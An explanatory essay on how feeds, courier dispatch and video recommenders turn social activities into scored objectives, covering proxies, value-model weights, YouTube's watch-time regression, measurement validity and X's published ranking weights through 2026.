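# How social activities become optimisation targets in deployed AI systems

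## From a social activity to a number a system maximises

Recommender systems are programs that choose a few items from a very large stock to show a person, such as posts in a social media feed, the next video, or headlines on a news site. Labour platforms use related programs to decide which courier gets an order or which driver gets a passenger, and often what the job pays. These programs affect how people keep up with friends, argue, read the news and earn a living. None of these activities has a built-in number to maximise, but a program needs one to choose among ten thousand posts or between two couriers, so somebody at the company has to supply it.

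A system's *objective* is the quantity it uses to choose among its options. Usually it is a formula S that scores each option, and the system picks the option with the highest score. If A is the set of options and x is everything the system has on record about the situation, the system picks the a in A that maximises S(a, x).

A human dispatcher can follow an instruction like "be quick, but be fair to the couriers" because she fills in what it leaves out, while a program has only the formula it is given. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of how turning an instruction into a formula can fail. If engineers encode "drive safely" as "always cede the right of way", the car may never make its turn at a busy junction. The engineers made the mistake when they wrote the objective, which the car follows perfectly.

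Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), observes that platform companies have broad goals, such as advertising revenue, satisfied users who come back, and perhaps some civic aims. These goals don't help a program decide what to show one user at one moment, because nobody has a good way to trace a single such decision to its long-term effect. *Engagement*, meaning users' recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, replies and viewing time, is available immediately and for every post, which is largely why platforms use it in the formula that chooses posts.

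### The chain, with a friend's post as the example

The conversion has seven steps.

1. Activity: what people do, and what they do it for.
2. Recorded events: the single actions that a company logs.
3. Target variable: the quantity that a model learns to predict.
4. Prediction: the model's estimate of that quantity for a new case.
5. Combined score: one number per option, usually built from several predictions.
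6. Choice: what the system does on the strength of the score.
7. Changed activity: what people do once they have adapted, which supplies the next round of events.

A woman might post that her father is home from hospital. If an old schoolfriend sees the post when he opens the app that evening, he will ring her. The two of them decide what this social activity is for.

Product designers decide which buttons the app has, and engineers decide what it logs. The app can log that the schoolfriend stopped at the post for four seconds, pressed Like or wrote a comment. It has no record of his phone call or of most slow reactions. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen points out in *How Twitter Gamifies Communication* that a Like typically captures a first impression, because a reader who comes to appreciate a difficult post weeks later is unlikely to go back and like it.

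Someone then has to choose something in the log to predict. The company would like to know whether the post is worth anything to the schoolfriend. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) uses the social-science term *construct* for something like this, which can't be observed directly and has to be inferred from things that can. Value to the user is a construct, and so is good work. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for a construct. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives the example of banks, which predict "creditworthiness" as the probability of a missed loan payment. Here the proxy might be whether the schoolfriend comments on the post, and it becomes the target variable once a model learns to predict it. All comments then count the same, whether the comment is "So glad to hear it" or an insult.

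Choosing a target is less of a technical matter than it looks. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) reports on six months spent with a corporate data science team. The team negotiated the problem as they went and rarely had explicit ethical considerations in mind. Their goal guided their search for data, but the data available influenced the goal just as much.

The prediction comes from *supervised learning*. Engineers give a model many past cases with known outcomes, such as whether a user who saw a post commented on it, and the training procedure adjusts the model until its outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. The model can then return a probability for a new post. Engineers choose the inputs, and training on past behaviour determines how the model uses them. According to Narayanan, the model in effect estimates how similar users engaged with similar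 posts, so it misses whatever is peculiar to a particular friendship unless the log contains some trace of it. Such estimates are weak for individuals and much better in the aggregate. Narayanan reports that on most platforms in 2023, users engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them.

The system now has to combine several predictions into one number. *How Platform Recommenders Work* (Thorburn, Bengani and Stray, 2022) describes the usual method, a *value model* that multiplies each predicted reaction by a weight and adds up the results. Real formulas have many more terms, but two are enough to show the effect of a weight. Suppose the model gives the hospital post a 20% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment, and gives a quarrel about parking 5% and 6%. If a like counts 1 and a comment counts 10, the hospital post scores 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50 and the quarrel scores 0.05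 + 0.60 = 0.65, so the quarrel ranks first. If a comment counts 4, the same predictions give scores of 0.32 and 0.29, and the hospital post ranks first. The two posts tie at a comment weight of 5. The score alone doesn't show which reactions produced it. A product team may set the weights by hand or, as Thorburn and colleagues note, let an algorithm tune them to raise another metric, such as *retention*, the rate at which users come back.

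*Ranking* is the sorting of options by score. In a typical recommender, it happens after automated filters have removed forbidden material and a model that uses less computation has narrowed the remaining options to about 500. Engineers often add rules afterwards, such as one that prevents several posts in a row from the same account. Users don't see anything ranked below the point where they stop scrolling. They also missed posts before feeds were ranked by engagement. Instagram reported that by 2016, before it introduced its algorithm, users were missing 70% of the posts in their feeds. A newest-first feed also has an objective, which is recency.

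The last step happens without anyone deciding on it. The woman notices that family news gets little response and that complaints about parking get forty comments, and she posts accordingly. In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) call this kind of shift exo-feedback, in which the domain changes in response to the system and the next model trains on what people do after the change. Nguyen adds that a visible score offers people a simpler aim than the one they came with, though they still have to adopt it. The general tendency of a measure to change its meaning once it becomes a target is called Goodhart's law.

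### The same chain for a courier

The same steps apply to a courier waiting for an order, except that the system now chooses among people who need the income. The service below is invented and simpler than real dispatch systems.

| Step | What happens | Who decides | What drops out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity | Two couriers wait on a wet evening, hoping to earn enough to make it worthwhile | The couriers, within the platform's terms | Nothing yet |
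| Recorded events | The app logs position, offers, refusals, pick-ups and deliveries | Engineers and product managers | The reason for a refusal; the hill on the way back |
| Target variable | Minutes to delivery; whether the courier refuses | Operations managers and data scientists | Careful riding, courtesy, the state of the food |
| Prediction | Courier A: 24 minutes, 10% chance of refusal. Courier B: 21 minutes, 40% | Engineers choose the inputs; past shifts do the rest | Whatever is different about tonight |
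| Combined score | Minutes plus 15 times the chance of refusal; the lowest score wins | Managers, who set the 15 | What either courier has earned so far |
| Choice | A scores 25.5 and B 27.0, so A gets the offer | The program, under the managers' rule | B's further wait |
| Changed activity | Couriers learn to accept bad orders and to wait near busy restaurants | Nobody in particular | The information that refusals used to carry |

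Minimising a number is the same as maximising its negative, so the system is still maximising an objective here. B would have delivered sooner, but he loses the order because of the 15, which is a management judgement about how much delay a refusal causes. At any value below 10, he would have won it. He may refuse often because many orders leave him a long unpaid ride home, but the formula treats that the same as laziness. It contains no term for earnings, although nothing technical prevents managers from adding one.

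In hiring, "good employee" can be replaced by a measure, much as "good courier" was replaced by minutes and refusals. Passi and Barocas describe an employer who wants personable sales staff but cannot define or measure "personable". The employer already has sales figures, so a "good" employee comes to mean one with high predicted sales.

### Testing and learning by trial

Companies compare versions of a formula with an *A/B test*. To choose between comment weights of 4 and 10, a company gives each weight to a randomly chosen group of users and counts, for example, how many in each group open the app on a given day. Because the groups are random, a difference too large to be chance is probably due to the weight. This works only if the treatment of one group doesn't affect the other. Narayanan notes that a harm to public debate reaches both groups, so the test shows no difference between them.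 In dispatch, if couriers under a new rule take orders away from couriers under the old one, the comparison can make the new rule look better than it is.

In *reinforcement learning*, a program tries actions, observes the rewards and revises its rule for choosing actions so as to raise the total reward. Gilbert and colleagues explain this with an imaginary video app. The *state* is the information the program has recorded about the situation, here the videos a user has watched and skipped. The *action* is the next video. The *reward* is a number the program receives after acting, such as minutes watched. A supervised learning system would be trained to predict minutes watched accurately, whereas this program is trained to increase them.

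The *horizon* is how far ahead the system looks when it adds up the total, and changing it can change which option the system picks. Suppose one video holds a viewer for 10 minutes tonight, after which he stays away, and another holds him for 6 minutes tonight and 6 on each of the next two nights. Over one night the first video wins, 10 to 6. Over three nights, if a minute each night counts nine tenths as much as a minute the night before, the second wins, with 6 + 5.4 + 4.86 = 16.26 to the first's 10. Gilbert and colleagues hold that neither a long nor a short horizon is good in itself, since planning further ahead brings more of people's conduct into the optimisation.

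In 2022 they wrote that the big social media sites still relied mostly on supervised models, though there was a push inside Google towards reinforcement learning. They also suggested that the two approaches are less distinct than they look, because a firm whose engineers deploy predictions, watch a metric and adjust the system is doing something like reinforcement learning by hand.

### Measured badly, wrong proxy, no single goal

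Critics of a feed or a dispatch system often complain that it optimises the wrong thing. This complaint can refer to three different problems, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

The mildest fault is that the proxy is sound but the system measures it badly. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system. The system computed a claimant's monthly income over a rolling one-month window, so a £1,000 salary paid on March 30 and another paid on April 29 could land in the same window. It would then treat the claimant as earning £2,000 a month and cut the benefit. Monthly income was a reasonable proxy, and a better window would fix the error. A courier app that records a delivery's time only when the phone regains its signal has the same kind of fault.

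A system can also record the wrong quantity accurately. Many American models that select patients for extra care use predicted costs as a proxy for need. Costs depend on access to care as well as on health, and Black and white patients with comparable needs had very different past costs. Jacobs and Wallach report that in one model Obermeyer and colleagues analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black. Correcting this required a different target; cleaner billing data would not have helped. Early news recommenders failed in the same way. They used clicks on headlines to measure how valuable articles were to readers, and the Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* attributes clickbait entirely to the difference between the two.

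A model's accuracy will not reveal either fault. Passi and Barocas give the example of arrests standing in for crime. If the test labels come from the same skewed records as the training labels, the model passes its test and nobody can see where it errs. Finding those errors takes separate evidence. *The Proxy Presumption* (2026) describes validation as an empirical task, in which researchers show that a measure correlates with the things it should be related to and not with the things it shouldn't. The arrest example also shows that the two faults are not sharply distinct. Passi and Barocas treat arrests as an inaccurate measurement of crime, while Jacobs and Wallach treat them as a proxy that cannot capture what crime is. Which fault applies depends largely on what the builders claim to be predicting.

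The remaining claim is that the activity has no single goal to measure. Nguyen writes that some people talk to persuade, some for friendship and some to find out what is true, and there is usually no way to compare these values precisely. A defender of Likes could reply that everyone presses the button for their own reasons, so the total reflects all of those purposes. Nguyen answers that Likes favour quick reactions, and that the total counts people without regard to how deeply each was affected. Both objections are fair, but they concern the proxy, and a button that invited slower or more searching responses might meet them. The argument that the values can't be compared precisely is harder to answer, because a better button would still not settle how much friendship is worth a given amount of truth.

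Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes of this last sort are about values, and that people should conduct them openly instead of burying them in mathematics. More measures will not end them. *The Measurement Revolution* (2026), which deals with economics, observes that AI has made new measures so easy to produce that researchers now choose which construct to measure, not just how to measure it. Feed designers already make choices of that kind. In *A New Framework for Understanding Algorithmic Feeds and How to Fix Them*, Edelson (2025) reports on a comparison of five platforms along four dimensions, including active commenting versus passive watching and familiar versus new material, and describes each dimension as a hard trade-off.

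A feed still has to rank some item first, and a delivery app has to assign each order to a courier. The customer wants the food soon, the restaurant wants it off the counter and the courier wants a decent hourly wage. With better data, managers can measure how many minutes an assignment rule saves and what it costs the courier, but the data can't settle how many minutes of the customer's time are worth a pound of the courier's pay.

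## Recording an activity and choosing what to predict

A program can learn only from what a company has recorded, and most social activities don't leave records by themselves. Organisations deal with this by rearranging an activity so that a computer can track it as it happens, which the computer scientist Philip Agre called "capture" in *Surveillance and Capture* (1994). He contrasted this with surveillance, under which people may carry on as before. The surveillance model of privacy uses visual metaphors such as "Big Brother is watching" and comes from experience of secret police, while the less familiar capture model takes its metaphors from language.

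### Agre's five stages, applied to conversation

Agre's *Changing Places* (2001) restates the model in five stages. In *analysis*, a systems analyst reduces an existing activity to a set of elements. In one of the paper's examples, a library, these include patrons, books, and actions such as checking a book out, returning it and declaring it missing. For conversation on a social network, they might be accounts, posts, comments, and actions such as replying, liking, sharing, following and blocking. Friendship becomes a link between two accounts, which either exists or doesn't.

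In the next stage, which Agre calls *articulation*, the analyst writes a grammar, a set of formal rules that generates every permitted sequence of actions. Online, a reply must attach to a post, an account can like a post only once, and a blocked account can't reply. A conversation becomes a tree of replies, which stops growing in the same way whether two friends silently drop a quarrel or one of them loses interest.

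*Imposition* makes people follow the grammar. A library might put a theft detector and a guard at the door so that nobody leaves with a book they haven't checked out. A social network needs no guard, because people using the app can do only what it has controls for. They can still phone each other, and the grammar itself leaves them plenty of room. *How platforms shape the parameters of agency* (Carrigan, 2023) includes Agre's comparison with English, whose speakers make endlessly many sentences from a finite set of words and rules. Agre was right that people can combine the units of a captured activity just as freely, but the computer still receives only those units.

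*Instrumentation* means installing a way to record the activity, such as bar codes on the library's books. Agre notes that this is straightforward when people act entirely through computers, because the grammar then corresponds directly to their commands. Pressing Like, for example, both performs the action and records it.

In *elaboration*, the organisation puts its records to further uses, good and bad. Agre's examples include marketing, giving advice and evaluating performance. Training a feed's ranking model is another such use. If the schoolfriend likes the hospital post, he means his like for the woman who wrote the post, and an engineer later uses it as a training example. Outside developers also build on the platform's grammar. *Regramming the Platform* identifies five ways their apps rework a platform's data and functions, including intensification, reduction and revival.

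In his July 1994 newsletter, excerpted by Elon University, Agre also applied these ideas to trucking companies that used wireless links to capture the workings of their trucks on the road. Courier apps capture the work of bicycle couriers in the same way. These apps can impose their grammar more firmly than a social network can, because a courier who never marks an order as delivered may not get paid for it.

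### What leaves an event and what doesn't

Some records don't come from commands. An app can log how long a post stayed on the screen, although the user never meant to report it. Agre discusses this shortcut, in which designers skip the grammar and record a rough proxy for what they want to know. His example is a public display with a camera, which counts a passer-by's glance as interest in the topic on show. He thinks such guesswork is reasonable when errors do little harm. It causes trouble once people care about the result, because they then want to control it, and people who used the display did ask for clearer cues. A feed user who notices that lingering over one crash video brings him more of them may start to scroll past them quickly, so his viewing time no longer reflects his interest as it did before.

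The table lists typical records for the two kinds of service, along with things that neither would normally log.

| | Feed | Courier app |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate actions | Likes, comments, shares, follows, hidden posts, survey answers | Going online, accepting or refusing an order, marking it collected or delivered |
| Traces left without a command | Seconds on screen, minutes watched, time of day, device | Position, speed, minutes spent waiting at the restaurant |
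| No event | A phone call prompted by a post; regret the next morning; the reason for an absence; effects on people without an account | The reason for a refusal; a kindness to a customer; worry about a bad rating; a near miss with a pedestrian |

A company can close some of these gaps. It can ask users the next morning whether they regret last night's viewing, though it hears only from those who answer. Its logs can show that someone stayed away for three weeks, which lowers measured retention, but not whether that person was on holiday or disgusted with the service. It mostly can't record offline conversations, and few users would want it to. People outside the service have no account to link events to. If a neighbour's parking draws forty comments and he doesn't use the app, its logs won't show how the comments affected him.

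The system's own earlier choices also affect the log. Southbridge Research's *Trying to understand this paper* reproduces an engineering paper's warning about implicit bias in such data, where a user may have clicked and watched a video simply because the system had ranked it high. A model trained on that click learns partly from the old ranking.

### Putting unlike things on one scale

Capture produces many kinds of events, and a program that has to choose needs a way to compare them. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens (1998) call this step *commensuration*, the comparison of different things according to a common metric. They treat it as both a technique and a form of power.

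Commensuration begins before anyone assigns weights to likes and comments. Once a company counts minutes watched, four minutes on how to dress a burn equal four minutes of a prank. The count discards the difference between them so that a program can compare millions of videos in one unit. Espeland and Stevens also consider what is at stake when people call something incommensurable. Feeds apply a practical version of this idea when a filter removes forbidden material whatever its score. By keeping that rule outside the formula, the company refuses to trade the matter for any amount of engagement. Espeland later worked with Michael Sauder on rankings and how people react to them, and they look back on that work in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021).

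### From a vague aim to a target variable

*Problem formulation* is the translation of a real-world problem into a prediction task. Suppose a manager at a video service asks for recommendations that are "worth people's time". Before training a model, somebody has to decide whose judgement counts and whether to assess a single showing of a video, an evening or a month. Somebody also has to choose a recorded outcome to predict, such as a click or a rating, and decide how long to wait for it. If the service waits only an hour, it will miss any benefit that comes later, such as a viewer cooking a recipe from the video a few days afterwards.

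Passi and Barocas call this discretionary work and argue that a project's fairness often depends as much on how people formulated the problem as on any property of the finished model. *Participatory Problem Formulation for Fairer Machine Learning Through Community Based System Dynamics* (2020) describes the usual process as ad hoc, informal and driven by intuition. It proposes that builders work with policy makers and the groups most at risk to draw up explicit causal models that allow for delayed effects and feedback loops.

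The form of the target matters even when everyone agrees on the outcome. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* cites research on tax audits in which a model can predict either the amount of misreported tax or whether that amount exceeds a threshold, and the choice greatly affects who gets selected. In a hypothetical case, one taxpayer has a 90% chance of having understated his tax by $2,000, and another has a 10% chance of having understated hers by $50,000. A model that predicts whether the amount exceeds $1,000 ranks him first. A model that predicts the dollar amount ranks her first, because her expected understatement is $5,000 and his is $1,800. Employment services that score jobseekers also have to choose a target and its form.

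### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube changed its target in much the same way, from a yes-or-no outcome to an amount. According to OutlierKit's *YouTube Satisfaction Signals*, a vendor's page that quotes YouTube's posts, the service measured clicks and views before 2011. That year, YouTube learned that clicking on a video doesn't mean the viewer watched it.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington, Adams and Sargin, 2016) describes a recommender with the usual narrowing and ranking stages. The ranking model predicts expected watch time rather than the probability of a click. It uses a modified form of logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. The modification is short, but it puzzled several readers, who worked it out for themselves. They include the bloggers bourneli, in *Notes of YouTube Recommendation 2016* (2020), and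 srome, in *Predicting Watch Time like YouTube via Weighted Logistic Regression*.

An *impression* is one showing of one video to one user. Take N impressions that look identical to the model, so that it gives all of them the same probability p. Users clicked on k of them, and T is the watch time after a click. In ordinary logistic regression, each clicked impression adds −ln p to the model's error and each unclicked one adds −ln(1 − p). Training looks for the p with the smallest total. The engineers multiply each clicked impression's error by its watch time T and leave the unclicked ones with a weight of 1. The total error is then

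−(ΣT) ln p − (N − k) ln(1 − p),

where ΣT is the sum of all the watch times. At the minimum the slope is zero, which gives ΣT/p = (N − k)/(1 − p). Rearranged, this is

p/(1 − p) = ΣT/(N − k).

The left-hand side is the *odds*. A logistic model computes a number z from its inputs and turns it into a probability. The odds equal e raised to the power z, so the engineers can rank videos by that quantity. The right-hand side is nearly the average watch time per impression, ΣT/N, but its denominator omits the k clicked impressions. This makes it larger than the average by a factor of 1/(1 − P), where P = k/N is the click rate. For small P, that factor is close to 1 + P.

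If a video gets 1,000 impressions, 20 clicks and 100 minutes of viewing, the learned odds are 100/980 = 0.102 minutes, against a true mean of 0.100 minutes per impression. Without the watch-time weights, the odds would be 20/980 = 0.020, which is the odds of a click. Suppose a second video gets 100 clicks from 1,000 impressions, but each click leads to only half a minute of viewing. A system that ranks by clicks would put the second video first because it has five times as many. Ranking by watch time would put it below the first video, because its learned odds are only 50/900 = 0.056.

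The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. If the same 100 minutes come from 200 clicks of half a minute each, the odds are 100/800 = 0.125, and the video ranks above one with the same true mean and fewer clicks. An engineer could remove the error by adding an unclicked copy of each clicked impression to the training data, which brings the denominator back to N. The derivation is exact only for impressions with identical model inputs. A real network shares its parameters across very different videos and only approximates these values.

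The engineers also measured the model's errors in minutes of watch time. According to *Video Recommednation*, npatta01's notes on the paper, they counted a clicked video's watch time as mispredicted whenever the model scored an unclicked video above it. Colyer (2016), in *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations*, reports that wider and deeper networks did better. This is good evidence that the model predicted watch time well, but the test didn't measure whether watch time was worth predicting.

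Other services still use viewing time as a target. *Tweedie Regression for Video Recommendation System* (2025) describes log loss weighted by viewing time as common practice and proposes predicting viewing time directly, with a loss function that works better when positive examples are scarce. In an online A/B test, the change increased both viewing time and revenue, the paper's stated aim. Viewing time may be a good proxy for revenue, but a company that claims to give viewers something valuable needs evidence beyond the time they spend watching.

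### Does watch time measure value to the viewer?

Jacobs and Wallach provide the tests for such a claim, starting with reliability. A measure is reliable if it gives similar results at different times when the construct hasn't changed. As an example of an unreliable measure, they cite a model based on pupils' test scores. It rated Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with over 26 years of experience, 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. One person's watch time on one evening is probably unreliable too, since a phone call can interrupt a video they were enjoying. Averages over many viewers should be much steadier.

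A measure can give consistent results and still measure the wrong thing. *Construct validity* is how well a measure captures the construct it is meant to measure. Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects and emphasise that it is always a matter of degree. The table applies their questions to the claim that watch time measures value to the viewer.

| Aspect | What it asks | How watch time does |
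|---|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the measurements look plausible? | Fairly well: people often leave videos that bore them |
| Content validity | Does the measure capture the whole construct, using only what is relevant to it? | Badly: a 40-second clip that helps someone stop a leak counts for less than an hour of half-watched chatter |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with other measures of the construct that have already proved sound? | Uncertain: ratings are an obvious comparison, but they need checking too |
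| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs by accident? | Badly: it also reflects the length of the video, its place in the list and the viewer's free time |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related things that are not part of the measure? | Testable: for example, whether viewers later say they are glad they watched |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what we have good reason to believe about the construct? | Testable: for example, whether people get more from videos they searched for than from ones that started by themselves |
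| Consequential validity | What happens when people use the measure, and is that acceptable? | Doubtful: video makers gain a reason to stretch their material |

Content validity has three parts. The first is whether people agree on what the construct is. Value to the viewer could mean enjoyment now or approval on reflection, and Jacobs and Wallach ask only that the builders state which they mean. The second is whether the measure draws on the right observable things, which minutes alone don't cover. The third is whether it combines them in the right way. A sum of minutes treats the fourth hour of an evening as worth as much as the first, which few viewers would accept.

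Measures that share a flaw can easily appear to have convergent validity. Jacobs and Wallach describe another teacher, Sarah Wysocki, who received a low score despite excellent reviews from her principal, colleagues and pupils' parents. That disagreement was informative because the reviews came from a separate source. But Jacobs and Wallach warn that a criminal risk score based on arrests will probably agree with other scores based on arrests, which hides the fault they share. Watch time might likewise agree with session length or visits per day without any of them measuring value.

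A model might forecast next week's watch time perfectly and still fail on predictive validity. In the health-care case, Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black and white patients with comparable predicted costs did not have comparable health. A video service could run a similar check by asking groups of viewers with equal watch time whether the time was well spent. If shift workers and students gave very different answers, the same number of minutes would not represent the same value for both groups.

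The failures on content and discriminant validity seem to me the most serious, because better prediction of minutes can't repair either of them.

### Surveys, and what YouTube predicts now

In the post that OutlierKit quotes, YouTube explains that it asks a sample of viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and then asks them why. Only videos with four or five stars count towards what it calls "valued watchtime". If a viewer watches for 100 minutes and gives high ratings to videos that took up 60 of them, only those 60 minutes count. Most people never see or answer a survey, so YouTube made the survey answer a target variable and trained a model to predict how everyone would respond.

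Surveys address part of the content problem, since a viewer can report that an hour was wasted, but they also introduce errors. Jacobs and Wallach cite research by Toma and colleagues, which found that both men and women overstate their height on dating websites, but men do so more often and by more. Errors that differ between groups don't cancel out in the average. Viewers may flatter themselves in a similar way, for instance by giving a worthy documentary five stars but never choosing to watch another. For people who don't answer surveys, the system bases its predictions on the answers of those who do, and the two groups may differ in ways the log doesn't record. Some researchers instead treat value as a hidden variable and estimate it from several signals.

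OutlierKit reports that watch time still counts alongside surveys. In PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90 of uploads in their feed youtube director says*, YouTube's Beaupré says the objective is long-term user value, which the company judges by whether people return and feel that the platform delivered. He adds that no single metric is a good indicator of value, and that YouTube doesn't want to assume all time spent is valuable.

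*Learned Ranking Function* (2024), a paper by Google engineers, describes a system, fully launched on YouTube, that uses predictions of short-term behaviour to rank videos for long-term satisfaction. The system models a user who works down a list and may click or give up, and it assigns an explicit value to giving up. It also keeps the trade-offs between several objectives stable when engineers change the model.

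These accounts come from YouTube, some through trade publications and vendors. They are good evidence that YouTube uses watch time and survey answers together, but they don't give the current weights or show how well predicted satisfaction matches what viewers would say a month later. The weights may also vary by device. In remarks quoted in OutlierKit's *Which YouTube Metric Matters Most?*, YouTube suggests that viewing time might matter more or less on a television, while likes and dislikes might matter more on a phone, where they are easier to press.

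## How a feed turns predicted reactions into one score

YouTube ranks videos by a mixture of predicted watch time and predicted survey answers, and many feeds mix a larger number of predictions. For one user and one post, the value model calculates

S = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ,

where each p is the predicted probability of a reaction and each w is its weight. A prediction can also be an amount, such as seconds of viewing. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, quote a formula from leaked TikTok documents that has four terms: the probabilities of a like, a comment and a play, and the expected playing time, each multiplied by a weight.

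X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented example. Twitter published its weights in 2023. X has since replaced the whole system, and it published the new weights in August 2026.

### One request, from a few thousand posts to 35

When a user opens the "For You" feed on X, the system first fetches her recent reactions and the list of accounts she follows. It then gathers candidate posts from two main sources, which X (2026) describes in documentation dated 15 May. A store called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts she follows. To find posts from other accounts, the system uses two neural networks. One turns her history into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for each post. The system multiplies her list by each post's list entry by entry, adds up the products and retrieves the posts with the highest totals.

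Before the feed scores posts, it filters out duplicates, old posts, the user's own posts, posts she has already seen, and posts from accounts she has blocked or with words she has muted.

A single model called Phoenix makes the predictions. It is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models, and X adapted it from Grok-1, a model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Phoenix takes the user's past reactions and a candidate post and returns a probability for each possible reaction. The May documentation lists 15 reactions, while the code released that month contains about 20. Eleven of the 15 are favourable or neutral, including a like, a reply, a repost, a click and a pause on the post. The other four are "not interested", mute, block and report.

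X's engineers write that they have "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature", meaning inputs that an engineer devises, such as a count of how often two users reply to each other. The model has to learn such patterns from past reactions instead. But in *The Public Code Behind xAI's "For You" Feed*, Aras found that the system still has a step that guesses the viewer's gender, as well as fields for a post's quality score and "slop score". The code Aras examined doesn't show how the live feed uses them.

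Phoenix scores each candidate independently of the others, so its scores can be stored and reused. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August code, the system keeps up to 750 scored posts for three minutes, so a quick refresh can bring back much the same feed. But Phoenix can't lower a post's score when five others carry the same news, so later steps have to deal with repetition.

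According to the same blogger, the system gathers a few thousand candidate posts for each request, selects 50 by score and shows 35. The other 15 replace any posts that a final round of checks removes, for example as spam or gore. Of these checks, 26 apply only to posts from accounts the user doesn't follow.

### The sum, worked through

Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, described Twitter's 2023 release as the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. Staff adjusted the formula's weights often and stored them outside the code, so Twitter had to publish them separately. PostEverywhere, a vendor's blog, reproduces the table of weights and credits it to Twitter's documentation. A like counted 0.5, a reply 13.5 and a report −369. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, a separate reading of the code, gives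 the same values for likes and replies.

This example uses two posts, invented probabilities and, to keep the sum short, only these three reactions. Post A could be the news that the father is home from hospital, and post B could be the quarrel about parking.

| Reaction | Weight | A: probability | A: points | B: probability | B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.015 |
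| Reply | 13.5 | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.04 | 0.540 |
| Report | −369 | 0.0001 | −0.037 | 0.0005 | −0.185 |
| Score | | | 0.148 | | 0.371 |

The user is three times as likely to like A as B, and five times as likely to report B as A. B still ranks first because of the reply term. If Twitter had given replies a weight of 1, A would score 0.023 and B −0.130, so A would rank first. The two posts would tie at a reply weight of about 6.1.

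The predictions matter as much as the weights. Suppose the model estimates the chance of a report on B at 0.0005, but the true chance is 0.0012. B's correct score is then 0.112, which puts it below A. The model's error was less than a tenth of a percentage point, and reports are so rare that the training data contain few examples of them.

Twitter also multiplied the scores of paying subscribers. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that the code could double a subscriber's score among people who didn't follow the account and quadruple it among those who did. Narayanan warned against assuming that this gave subscribers two to four times the audience. In the example, doubling A's score to 0.296 leaves it behind B, while quadrupling it to 0.592 puts it ahead. A multiplier's effect depends on the competing posts and on how users react to the new order.

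### X's releases of 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish the new system's code within seven days and to update it monthly, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops*. X put the code on GitHub, in a repository named x-algorithm under xAI's account. The May version added a module for advertisements and a small pre-trained model, so that outsiders could run retrieval and ranking themselves. But Aras found the code that assembles the feed doesn't compile, because it refers 18 times to a module missing from the release. The code showed that X multiplied each prediction by a weight, but this version left out the weights used in production.

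X added the numbers on 13 August. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, describes the new material as the code that filters posts and a configuration with working weights. The table compares the main values with those from 2023. The 2026 values come from *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a marketing agency's transcription. Apart from rounding, they match the values Social Media Today took from Business Insider.

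| Predicted reaction | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author then engages with | 75 | Not listed |
| Copying the post's link | Not listed | 20 |
| Following the author | Not listed | 4 |
| Each second spent on the post | Not listed | 0.004 |
| "Not interested" | −74, for all negative feedback | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | Not listed separately | −58.8 |
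| Blocking the author | Not listed separately | −31.2 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply one viewer's predicted probabilities, not the number of likes or reports that a post already has. Many people missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. According to a comment in X's code, the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often people perform it. Suppose a user likes 2% of the posts she sees and copies the link of 0.05%. The like term then adds 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 to an average post's score, and the copied-link term adds the same amount, 0.0005 × 20 = 0.01, although its weight is 40 times as large.

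A term with a tiny weight can still add a lot to the score. If the model predicts that a user will spend 25 seconds on a post and supplies that figure in seconds, the time term adds 0.10, as much as a 20% chance of a like. In 2023 Narayanan approved of Twitter's apparent decision not to predict whether users would pause on a post, arguing that optimising for such involuntary reactions spreads trashy material that people can't help staring at. X now predicts viewing time and includes it in the score.

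X had also changed its treatment of replies shortly before it released the weights. In August, Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quoted Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying that the study no longer described the feed. Bier said the reply prediction was the largest cause of ragebait, posts written to make people angry, because angry replies led the system to show people more of the same. He said that in July X had given the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts, and that this reduced the problem. In the published code, the increase is fourfold. For an original post by someone the viewer follows and who follows her back, X adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5, bringing it to 20.

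With the August weights and no friendship involved, post A scores 0.077 and post B, the quarrel, scores 0.098, so B still narrowly ranks first. If only A comes from a friend, its score rises to 0.227 and it overtakes B. If both posts come from friends, B rises to 0.698 and ranks first again, because the friend bonus adds most where a reply is most likely. The change therefore moves attention from strangers' quarrels to friends' posts, but it doesn't favour friendly conversation over quarrelling among friends.

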